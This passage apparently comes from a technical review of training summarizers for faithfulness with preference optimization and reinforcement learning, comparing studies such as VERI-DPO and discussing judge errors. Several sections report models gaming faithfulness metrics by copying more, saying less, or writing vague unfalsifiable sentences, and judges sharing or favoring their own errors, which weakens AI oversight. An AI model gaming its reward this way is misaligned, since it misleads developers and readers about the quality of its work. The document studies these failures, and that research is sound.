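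She and her colleagues tested comprehension more directly. They turned the errors that annotators had found into 1,484 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, such as whether Boris or Brian would fetch the clothes. GPT-4 got 18.5% wrong, ChatGPT 26.1% and Llama-2-7B 47.7%, which is little better than guessing. The questions are unusually hard because they target places where summarizers had already failed, but a judge has to be right in those places.

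All these models date from 2023, and current judges are probably much better. The close match described earlier between GPT-4o and an expert auditor on customer support notes suggests this. None of these tests measures how often a method correctly ranks two summaries of the same conversation. TofuEval could be used to test this because it has up to five annotated summaries per topic.

### Training on faithful and corrupted summaries

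Researchers tried contrasting good and bad dialogue summaries before DPO existed. *CONFIT* (2021) made its bad summaries by damaging the dialogue instead of the summary. For example, a program deleted 30% of the sentences and had the model summarize the rest, so the model had to fill the gaps itself. Training then increased the distance between the model's internal representations of good and bad summaries.

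Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024), in *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT write three summaries meant to be faithful for every dialogue in SAMSum and DialogSum, then alter each one to introduce errors. The altered versions were better when the prompt also asked ChatGPT to explain the errors. Zhu and colleagues used these summaries to train BART, PEGASUS and Flan-T5, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

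They did not use DPO. Their first method, sequence-level distillation, is ordinary SFT on the human reference plus ChatGPT's faithful summaries. The other two also use the unfaithful summaries. One adds a margin loss,

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\Big(0,\; \theta + \max_{y \in \mathcal{N}} s(y) - \min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} s(y)\Big),$$

where $s(y)$ is the model's average log-probability per token, $\mathcal{P}$ the faithful summaries and $\mathcal{N}$ the unfaithful ones. The loss is zero once the least probable faithful summary beats the most probable unfaithful one by $\theta$. The other contrastive method works on internal representations, pulling the faithful summaries together and pushing the unfaithful ones away.

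The table gives AlignScore on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset and model | SFT on references | SFT with ChatGPT's summaries | Margin loss added | Representation loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum, BART | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| SAMSum, PEGASUS | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| SAMSum, Flan-T5 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DialogSum, BART | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| DialogSum, PEGASUS | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
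| DialogSum, Flan-T5 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Most of the gain came from better examples to imitate. The unfaithful summaries added between 0 and 0.04 with the representation loss, and the margin loss made PEGASUS slightly worse. In FeedSum, by contrast, DPO on pairs clearly outperformed SFT on the best summaries. The results differ possibly because ChatGPT introduced the errors deliberately, so they may not resemble the ones BART or PEGASUS would make.

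Flan-T5 scored 0.89 on SAMSum after training on only 300 dialogues without any human references, and 0.91 with 13,000. Training on so few dialogues without references is useful for a company that can't share its conversations and has no summaries of them.

The AlignScore results call for some caution because Zhu and colleagues also used the metric, on separate development data, to choose which version of each model to keep. The human references scored only 0.80 and 0.82 on AlignScore, below nearly all the models trained on ChatGPT's summaries. But the SAMSum references scored higher than every trained model on an LLM rating from 1 to 5 (4.80 against at most 4.74), so the two metrics can't both be right about the references. Perhaps AlignScore gives higher scores to the longer, message-by-message style that the models learned from ChatGPT. In an example from the paper, the top-scoring summary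 goes through a chat about a phone number in order and ends by noting that the two people said goodbye.

### Rewards and reasoning for multi-role dialogue

Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, train a summarizer to reason about a conversation before summarizing it. The training has two stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, writes out reasoning for each dialogue. It identifies the speakers, infers what they want, extracts the main content and checks it against the dialogue. A smaller model learns from this reasoning and the reference summaries through SFT.
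2. The smaller model then trains with GRPO, writing four summaries of each dialogue.

The reward combines similarity in meaning to the reference summary (BERTScore, weight 1), word overlap with it (ROUGE, 0.5), closeness to its length (0.3), and a "principle" score from a reward model (1). The principle score weights coverage of key information at 40%, understanding of implied motives and attitudes at 30%, faithfulness at 20% and conciseness at 10%. Faithfulness therefore makes up only about 7% of the total weight.

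The method was tested on two datasets. On CSDS, a set of Chinese customer service dialogues, Qwen2.5-7B's ROUGE-1 rose from 51.11 after SFT to 59.05 after GRPO, though the reward included ROUGE. The CSDS experiment left out the principle score and did not measure faithfulness, because the paper's detector doesn't work on Chinese dialogues.

On SAMSum, each summary was split into claims, and a separate detector checked each claim against the chat. "Preference" in the next table is the score of a second model, WorldPM, trained to predict which text people would prefer.

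| System | Faithfulness | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.755 | 0.497 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.635 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 0.614 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning, no principle score | 0.666 | 0.444 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning, with principle score | 0.796 | 0.556 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, no principle score | 0.685 | 0.488 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, with principle score | 0.835 | 0.668 |

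The principle score raised faithfulness by 0.13 to 0.15, while having the model reason first added only 0.02 to 0.04. This is the best evidence in the study, because the compared models differ in only one component and the reward didn't use the detector. It doesn't show which of the four criteria helped, and the table has no row for Qwen3 after SFT alone.

The comparison with GPT models is much weaker. Each of the six GPT models has identical ROUGE and BERTScore results on the Chinese and English datasets, so at least one table must be wrong. These models' low faithfulness scores are also surprising, because She and colleagues' annotators found errors in only 11.3% of GPT-4's summaries. The detector may be penalizing legitimate paraphrases. It would be risky to conclude that a fine-tuned Qwen3 is more faithful than GPT-5.

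### DPO on recorded speech

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning*, provide the only direct test of DPO here. Their model at Microsoft, built on Phi-4MM, summarizes audio without making a transcript first. DPO was the last of three training stages:

1. SFT on a million recordings. GPT-4.1 used the transcripts to write an instruction and a summary for each.
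2. Distillation. The model wrote its own summaries from the audio, and GPT-4o, working with text, supplied the probabilities it would have given to each token. The model learned to match them.
3. DPO. The model wrote two summaries of a recording and GPT-4.1 picked the better one. The researchers discarded the pair if GPT-4.1 had no clear preference.

GPT-4.1 also used the transcript to grade each summary from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, style, invented content and whether it followed the instructions. The tests used Golden3 (short English meetings), AMI (English meetings averaging 32 minutes) and FLORAS (YouTube recordings in other languages).

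| Model | Golden3 | AMI | FLORAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 4.97 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| After distillation | 6.05 | 5.75 | 4.93 |
| After DPO | 6.36 | 6.26 | 5.74 |
| GPT-4o on transcripts | 6.57 | 6.75 | 6.82 |

DPO added 0.31, 0.51 and 0.81 points, with the largest gain on FLORAS, where distillation had lowered the grade. Distillation had improved the model's summaries but sometimes made it repeat itself. When asked to list the TV shows in one conversation, it kept repeating "How to Get Away". Ling and colleagues say DPO effectively reduced such hallucinations, but they give no count.

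Any judge can easily spot this kind of repetition, but the grades can't show whether DPO also corrected subtler errors, such as assigning a task to the wrong person. GPT-4.1 wrote the SFT summaries, chose the better summary in each DPO pair and graded the final test, so any preference it has for a certain style could have influenced every stage and raised the final scores.

Ling and colleagues also applied DPO to the released Phi-4MM without distillation. Grades rose from 5.02 to 5.53 on Golden3, from 4.55 to 5.20 on AMI and from 4.69 to 5.36 on FLORAS. Distillation alone reached 6.03, 5.32 and 4.84. In their table, DPO beat distillation only on FLORAS, although they write that it did so on AMI too.

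## Does the summarizer become more faithful only by copying or saying less?

A summarizer can raise the share of its claims that the source supports without correcting any mistakes. Suppose a summary of the bridge item makes five claims: Brenfield has closed the bridge, an engineer found cracks, repairs will take six weeks, the city will pay, and the engineer was Tom Lund. The source supports the first four, so the summary scores 80%. The table compares it with three alternatives. The five key facts are the four supported claims and the new bus route, and completeness is the share of these facts that a summary contains.

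| Summary | Supported claims | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five claims | 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong name removed | 4 of 4 | 100% | 80% |
| Cut to the closure and the cracks | 2 of 2 | 100% | 40% |
| Article's first sentence, copied | 1 of 1 | 100% | 20% |

A developer wants the summarizer to remove the wrong name. A summary cut to two claims also scores 100% but loses half of the supported content, and a single copied sentence scores 100% with even less. If the labels depend on faithfulness alone, any of these three can be the chosen summary and the five-claim version the rejected one.

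### Measuring copying and omission

The simplest measure of extractiveness is the share of a summary's words that also appear in the source. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) call this coverage, a word that other papers use for completeness. They also measure density, the average length of the copied spans. In the faithful bridge summary from the first section, 20 of the 22 words appear in the article, so coverage is 91%. But those 20 words form ten separate spans, so density is only two words. Pham and colleagues count a word as copied only if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also occurs in the source. By that rule, only "closed the Mill Road bridge" counts, and the share drops to 23%. Extractiveness figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

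Completeness scores have a similar problem because they depend on which model extracts the claims. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) measures completeness by having a model extract claims from the article and computing the share that the summary supports. Gemma-27b extracted about 14 claims per article on average and GPT-4o about 22. A summary can look more complete when the extractor produces fewer, broader claims, so only scores from the same extractor are comparable.

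Length and the number of supported claims are easier to measure because they need no list of key facts. But a model can also pad its answers with claims too vague to be wrong. When Pham and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded only the share of supported sentences, it learned to write sentences such as "A film was made." Its answers scored 99.8% on that measure but contained the correct short answer 0.5% of the time.

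Copying doesn't guarantee faithfulness. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) lists five ways copied sentences can mislead, including pronouns that lose their referent and sentences that lose the context they depend on. In the group chat about the bridge, a summary could copy Tom's message, "Janet, can you send Mia the inspection report?", but leave out Janet's reply passing the job to Omar. Readers would then expect the report from Janet.

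### How copying and omission raise the score

Copying raises the score because sentences in a model's own words are wrong more often. In RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs that people have labeled for errors, Pham and colleagues found errors in 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote in their own words and in 1.9% of the copied ones. Let $s_a$ and $s_c$ be the shares of own-word and copied sentences that the source supports, and $\rho$ the share of sentences that are copies. The faithfulness score is then

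$$F = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

With the RAGTruth error rates, a model that copies 40% of its sentences scores 91.9% and one that copies 80% scores 96.0%, even though the sentences they write themselves are equally unreliable.

Preference training by itself pushes models to copy more and say less. Pham and colleagues' DPO run on Qwen3.5-9B, described earlier, raised the share of copied words from 38.8% to 53.4% and shortened the average answer from 74 to 56 words. Choi and colleagues saw a similar drift toward copying over repeated rounds of MPO. When Pham and colleagues repeated their run with pairs in which both answers copied about equally, the copied share rose only to 44.9%, but the share of supported sentences rose by only 3.3 points instead of 7.5. More than half of the original gain therefore seems to have depended on differences in copying within the pairs. Each figure comes from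 a single run on question answering, so the exact proportion may not hold for summaries.

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest evidence on whether summarizers become more faithful by saying less. Roit and colleagues trained T5 summarizers on XSum with reinforcement learning, using an entailment model's classification as the reward and penalizing drift from the original model. The largest model's summaries shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens, and the share of their words found in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%. They also examined 60 summaries whose classification had changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of these, the model had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters,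 wrote summaries half as long as the references by the end of training.

Human raters nevertheless preferred the largest model's shorter summaries. They judged 56.6% of the summaries to be fully supported, compared with 27.3% before training, and found the important information in 78.0%, compared with 61.6%. The original model had learned from XSum's references, so many of the details missing from the shorter summaries were probably invented. The result may not carry over to longer summaries, because a one-sentence summary of a news story has little room for a second important fact that training could remove.

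### Comparing summarizers that copy equally much

Ladhak and colleagues wanted to know how much faithfulness a method gains beyond what extra copying would bring, which they call effective faithfulness. Their test has four steps:

1. Sort the training examples into four equal groups by the share of the reference summary's words that come from the article.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of BART on each group. The four models differ in how much they copy, but nothing in their training aims at faithfulness.
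3. Have three annotators judge each model's summaries of the same 200 articles, and plot faithfulness against the share of copied words. The four points form a curve.
4. Place the new method on the same plot. It has improved effective faithfulness only if it lies above the curve.

The test used Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, and WikiHow. It covered two methods: Loss Truncation, which drops the training examples that the model fits worst, and DAE training, which uses only the parts of the reference summaries that an automatic metric accepts. The table gives the Gigaword results, with the last two columns interpolated linearly between the four control models.

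| System | Copied words | Faithful summaries | Curve at the same copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all training data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation and DAE training score three or four points higher than ordinary BART, but neither reaches the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most such gains come from copying. That may be a little harsh, because ordinary BART is well below the curve and both methods close most of that gap. The differences are also small, since one point is six of the 600 annotator votes. On WikiHow, DAE training scored above the curve.

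Their own method, the selector, takes the summaries of all four control models, uses FactCC retrained on the human labels to discard those that look unfaithful, and picks the least extractive one left. On Gigaword it copied less than ordinary BART and was slightly more faithful. When human verdicts replaced FactCC, the same kind of selection reached 98.0% faithfulness with only 63.6% copied words, so the selector is limited more by the scorer than by the available summaries. The rule could also label training pairs by choosing the least extractive summary that passes a faithfulness check.

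Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found a way to vary copying without training extra models. While the summarizer writes, their method multiplies the probability of a copied span of $|f|$ words by

$$\lambda_h = 2^{-|f|^2/h^2}.$$

With $h = 4$, a copied span of four words halves the probability, and one of eight words cuts it to a sixteenth. The inverse factor rewards copying. Annotators judged 91.2% of the sentences from a BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail to be faithful. Rewarding copying raised this to 94.8% without further training, while a strong penalty lowered it to 76.7%.

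This gives developers an easy control for any DPO experiment. They can make the original summarizer copy as much as the DPO-trained one, then compare their faithfulness scores. If the scores are equal, DPO has only taught the model to copy more.

### VERI-DPO: pairs that must keep their content

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, tried to prevent omission while building the preference pairs. Their method, VERI-DPO, trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the part of a hospital discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay, based on excerpts from the patient's MIMIC-III records.

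The labels come from a verifier, an 8-billion-parameter medical model fine-tuned on claims labeled by clinicians. For each claim, it retrieves evidence from the patient's record and classifies the claim as supported, contradicted, or not addressed by that evidence. On development data, only about 29% of the claims it confidently flagged as contradicted really were, and it caught 18% of the true contradictions. A flag is still informative, since contradictions made up only about 8% of all claims.

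Liu, Ni and colleagues therefore never treat a single verdict as a label. They add up the verdicts for a whole summary:

$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12) - 2dn - 2m.$$

Here $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims, and $n$ is their total. The fourth term rewards summaries for making more claims, up to 12. The last two terms penalize repetition and boilerplate, where $d$ is the repeated share and $m$ is the number of boilerplate phrases.

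The model writes eight summaries for each prompt, and two of them become a pair only under these conditions:

- The chosen summary's $U$ is at least 2 higher.
- The numbers of claims differ by at most six.
- The chosen summary has at most two contradicted claims, and at most one that the verifier flagged with confidence.
- The rejected summary has at least one confident flag.

The bridge summary with the wrong engineer has four supported claims and one contradicted claim, so $U = 4 - 3 + 1.25 = 2.25$. Removing only the name gives $4 + 1 = 5$, a lead of 2.75, and the two summaries can form a pair. The version cut to two claims gets $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$, and its lead of 0.25 is too small to form a pair. The limit of six claims would not have blocked this pair, but the formula does because it counts supported claims instead of computing their share.

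There were 30 prompts for each of 72 patients, and 1,513 of these 2,160 prompts produced a preference pair. The verifier flagged an average of 0.5 claims as contradicted in the chosen summaries and 4.8 in the rejected ones. With a difference that large, the preference label is probably right even if many individual flags are wrong.

As a second safeguard, after training, Liu, Ni and colleagues compared several versions of the trained model on 48 development prompts. They chose the one with the lowest rate of contradicted claims among those that met three conditions. The model's average length had to be at least 95% of the untrained model's, its average number of claims could fall by no more than 0.5, and at least 80% of its outputs had to pass a quality check.

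The table gives results for 120 prompts from 20 other patients. GPT-4o was not used to build the pairs or choose the model. The best-of-eight system writes eight summaries and uses the verifier to keep one, without any training.

| System | Contradicted claims, verifier | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 | 1,855 |
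| SFT on the chosen summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 | 2,159 |

The measured drop is much larger with the verifier that built the pairs than with GPT-4o. Even by GPT-4o's count, the rate nearly halved, and it fell for 18 of the 20 patients. The summaries also became 16% longer and contained more supported claims, so saying less can't explain the gain. SFT on the same chosen summaries helped little, but best-of-eight sampling came fairly close to preference training.

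Two researchers in medical text generation, neither a practicing clinician, also compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written them. Of their 100 verdicts on faithfulness, 56 favored VERI-DPO and 18 the untrained model. On keeping medically important information, 47 favored VERI-DPO and 20 the untrained model.

The gain was much smaller on newer records. Liu, Ni and colleagues fixed every detail of the evaluation in advance and ran it on 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV. The share of claims that GPT-4o judged contradicted fell from 11.2% to 10.2%. Both models made about ten claims per summary, and VERI-DPO's summaries were 4% shorter. The strict definition of faithfulness also counts unaddressed claims as failures. The share of summaries in which GPT-4o found at least one contradicted or unaddressed claim fell from 75.9% to 67.6%.

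They also trained models on pairs built with some of the rules removed, three times for each version:

| Rules for building pairs | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 7.4% | 13.1 | 0.018 |
| No limits on contradictions | 7.1% | 13.9 | 0.008 |
| No controls on content or repetition | 8.6% | 12.4 | 0.090 |
| Random pairs | 10.2% | 11.6 | 0.084 |

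Without the controls, the labels depended on a summary's average verdict per claim, the kind of score that favors the cut-down bridge summary. The chosen summaries had 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones on average. This did only modest damage, since the trained model still wrote at least as many supported claims as the untrained one. Repetition was almost as high with random pairs, so the controls may have removed a tendency the model already had. The version without the controls dropped several at once, and no version tested the gates, so it is unclear which safeguard mattered most. Liu, Ni and colleagues don't report any measure of copying.

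### Which remedies work?

**Combined scores.** The easiest remedy is to add a second quality to the label. In FeedSum, training on the average of three scores produced summaries that kept more key facts but were slightly less faithful than those from training on faithfulness alone. *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines scores more strictly, using the lowest of several quality scores as the reward, so a summarizer gains nothing by improving its best quality further. This and a second method for balancing the rewards outperformed the baseline on CNN/DailyMail and on BillSum, a set of US bills.

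However, a score that combines faithfulness and abstractiveness can favor less faithful summaries even when it gives faithfulness more weight. Dreyer and colleagues propose a score that counts faithfulness twice and abstractiveness once. For their CNN/DailyMail model, the strong penalty on copying raised this score from 66.7 to 74.7 while the share of faithful sentences fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. Using this score as a training label would reward a large increase in errors.

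The size of the tradeoff between completeness and conciseness is also less certain than it looks. Liu, Ding and Henao report that FeedSum summaries that score high on one tend to score lower on the other, and they estimate that conciseness falls by 1.0 to 1.8 for each gain of 1 in completeness. But their description suggests that they kept only summaries with a high score on at least one of the two, and that selection would itself create a negative relation. Two unrelated scores, spread evenly between 0 and 1, would have a rank correlation of about −0.6 among the cases where either exceeds 0.8.

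To keep DPO from simply teaching the model to write less, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) samples ten answers to each question and pairs only those that clearly differ in accuracy and have similar lengths. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), the preferred answers tended to be shorter for Phi-3 but longer for Llama3. Balancing the lengths led to answers with more claims but lower accuracy. Pham and colleagues matched pairs on copying instead, which removed part of the gain along with part of the copying, though some of the lost gain may not have been real.

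Pham and colleagues also tried penalizing copying in the reinforcement learning reward. Qwen3.5-9B then copied much less, but it declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. With a penalty for drifting from the original model, copying stayed at its old level and refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%.

Their own method credits each sentence separately, and only if the passages support it, most of it is not copied, and it adds information beyond the question. Across four models, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the median number of their own sentences that were supported rose by 46%. Human annotators found 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. A close paraphrase still earns credit. The method would also need some adaptation for summarization, where there is no question to compare with.

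VERI-DPO has the best evidence on summaries, because people confirmed that its summaries kept more information. Its rules would be easy to combine with a limit on copying, applied either within each preference pair or as a fourth gate.

### When an omission does harm

Leaving out a detail is harmless when the source never supported it, as with many of the details that Roit and colleagues' model dropped. It is also acceptable when the summary only has to help a reader decide whether to open the article. ChatGPT preferred the more detailed summaries that Ye and colleagues' models wrote before training, but a news reader who wants the missing details can click through to the article.

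A discharge summary is different, because doctors and patients act on it without rereading the record. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians, who did not know who or what had written each summary, rated the LLM's versions about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. The total scores were equal, at 14 out of 15, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the LLM's. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also prone to omit clinically relevant information in summaries of 100 emergency visits.

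Suppose doctors stop a patient's blood thinner before an operation and tell her not to restart it until her check-up. A summary that describes the operation and the wound care but omits this instruction can still be faithful, and she may go home and take the drug. The omission is harder for her to catch than a wrong instruction, which she could at least question. The gates in VERI-DPO would not catch it either, since a sentence about her diet would make up for the missing length and claim. For clinical pairs, a developer could list the facts every summary must contain, such as changed medicines and warning signs, and never label a summary that lacks one of them as chosen, whatever its faithfulness score.

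## What happens when the judge makes the same mistakes as the summarizer?

The rules against copying and omission work only if the judge can recognize an unsupported statement. The summarizer and judge are often similar language models trained on much the same text, so the judge may tend to accept the same statements that the summarizer tends to invent. A *shared error* is a mistake that the summarizer makes and the judge misses or even prefers. Shared errors are hard to notice because a judge that gets most labels right can still train the summarizer to make one kind of mistake more often.

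### How mostly correct labels can teach an error

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training pairs, each with one faithful and one unfaithful summary. In 700 pairs, the unfaithful summary contains a wrong name, like the bridge summary that calls Tom Lund the engineer, and the judge labels 95% of these pairs correctly. In the other 300, the unfaithful summary adds a plausible cause that is not in the source, like the heavy lorries. The added cause makes the summary look more informative, and the judge prefers it to the faithful one 60% of the time.

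The judge gets 665 labels right in the first group and 120 in the second, or 78.5% overall. That is respectable, and similar to the 77% of pairs that AlignScore ordered correctly in the test by Ri and colleagues.

But the average hides what the summarizer learns from each group. Let $q$ be the share of a group's labels that favor the faithful summary, and $m$ the margin by which the trained model favors it. If the model can tell the two kinds of error apart, it fits each group separately, and the average DPO loss for a group is

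$$-q \log \sigma(m) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-m).$$

This is lowest where $\sigma(m) = q$. At that point, training has multiplied the odds of the faithful summary over the unfaithful one by $(q/(1-q))^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $19^2 = 361$ for wrong names and $(0.4/0.6)^2 \approx 0.44$ for invented causes. If the model wrote the unfaithful version 20% of the time before training, the results are:

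| Error | Pairs | Right labels | Wrong labels | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 700 | 665 | 35 | 20% | 0.1% |
| Invented cause | 300 | 120 | 180 | 20% | 36% |
| Both | 1,000 | 785 | 215 | 20% | 11% |

The overall error rate nearly halves, but invented causes nearly double. A developer who looks only at the total would call this a success. The judge would rate the result even higher, because it counts most of the new invented causes as improvements.

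The damage comes from how the 215 wrong labels are distributed between the two kinds of error. If the judge were right 78.5% of the time on both, the same formula would bring both error rates down to about 2%. A judge that could not detect invented causes would split its labels evenly, so $m = 0$ and the rate of invented causes would stay at 20%. The rate rises only if the judge prefers summaries with invented causes.

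Real training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and a model that learns not to invent names may also become more cautious about causal claims. Still, a labeler's overall accuracy is a poor guide to what a model will learn from its labels.

### Does a second judge help?

The agreement filter keeps a pair only if both judges prefer the same summary. Its effect on the 300 pairs with invented causes depends on which of those pairs the second judge gets wrong. The next table assumes that the judges decide independently within this group, and its last column uses the same formula as before.

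| Judges that must agree | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them | Invented causes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 300 | 60% | 36% |
| First judge and one with the same weakness | 156 | 69% | 56% |
| First judge and two with the same weakness | 84 | 77% | 74% |
| First judge and one that errs 20% of the time | 132 | 27% | 3% |

With a second judge that has the same weakness, both judges prefer the invented cause in 36% of the pairs and the faithful summary in 16%. The filter keeps these 52%, so the invented cause is preferred in 69% of the kept pairs (36/52). A third such judge raises that share further. Voting amplifies a preference that all the judges have, even though developers add judges to cancel out individual mistakes.

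This problem is easy to miss because the filter still looks useful overall. If the second judge is also right on 95% of the wrong names, the filter keeps about 790 of the 1,000 pairs and raises the share of correct labels from 78.5% to 86%, even though the labels on invented causes get worse.

A second judge that is wrong 20% of the time on both kinds of error is less accurate than the first on names and barely more accurate overall, at 80%. Yet using the two together leaves only 43 wrong labels among 671 pairs, or 6%, because their weaknesses differ. On invented causes, the second judge alone would do better than the two together, with 20% wrong instead of 27%, but the developer would first have to know which judge to trust on which kind of error.

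The two scorers that Ye and colleagues combined agreed on 63% to 73% of pairs. If each scorer ordered 75% of pairs correctly and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 62.5%. The observed agreement is at or somewhat above that level, which suggests that their mistakes overlap only to a limited extent. But the 75% accuracy is a guess, because nobody labeled those pairs by hand, and many of them probably contained no real difference in faithfulness.

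### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Two accurate judges agree often even if their mistakes have nothing in common, so raw agreement is a bad measure of shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

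Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. The score is 0 when the models overlap no more than chance and 1 when they overlap completely. The CAPA version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. With only two options, as in a preference pair, the simple formula is enough for a first check.

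Suppose two judges each label 80% of pairs correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, then $\kappa = (0.90 - 0.68)/0.32 \approx 0.69$, and both are wrong on 15% of pairs. Keeping only the pairs on which the judges agree would then leave 17% of the labels wrong instead of 6%. A developer could run this test with a few hundred human-labeled pairs.

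Goel and colleagues used CAPA in three experiments. In the first, nine open models judged 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to the judge's. Judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

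Part of that correlation reflects ability, since good models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. The effect tended to be larger for small judges. Excluding the judge's own answers therefore does not make an evaluation neutral, because the bias extends to models that resemble the judge.

The second experiment is closer to training on automatic labels. Goel and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four smaller ones, across 15 language tasks. The larger models gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the labeler's. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the gain was −0.85, and it fell to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy.

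However, the larger models did not simply copy their labelers' mistakes. On test questions that the labeler got wrong but the larger model could answer after training on correct labels, the larger model was still right 71.9% of the time after training on the labeler's labels, apparently because it could rely on what it already knew. This is a reason for some optimism, but when the summarizer and the judge share an error, the summarizer has no better knowledge to rely on.

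In the third experiment, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, random guesses among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture overlapped more, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

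A judge from another company reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Replacing an older judge with a stronger one may reduce the total number of errors while increasing their overlap with the summarizer's. The cause is unclear. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not seem to make errors much more diverse.

None of these experiments measured faithfulness. A judge of summaries can consult the source, so gaps in its knowledge should matter less than they do in a multiple-choice exam, but beliefs it shares with the summarizer could matter a lot. In the experiments by Zahraei and colleagues described in the first section, models had much more trouble summarizing documents that contradicted what models take to be true. A judge with the same beliefs as the summarizer might accept a summary that changed such a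 document's claims to fit those beliefs.

### Do judges favor their own writing?

A model can also prefer a summary because of who wrote it. To test this, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B summarize 1,000 articles from each of XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, answering in separate prompts which summary was better and which one it had written. Because the order of the summaries affects the answers, Panickssery and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the results. Reversing the order changed the preferred summary in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2.

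All three models favored their own summaries, and GPT-4 recognized its own 73.5% of the time. Favoring their own would be reasonable if those summaries were better, and the study did not use human ratings to check quality. But quality can't fully explain the preferences, because when two models judged each other's summaries, the rates at which they preferred their own added up to more than 100%. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own summary to Llama's for 70% of articles and Llama preferred its own to GPT-4's for 45%, then for at least 15% of articles both preferred their own, and they can't both be right.

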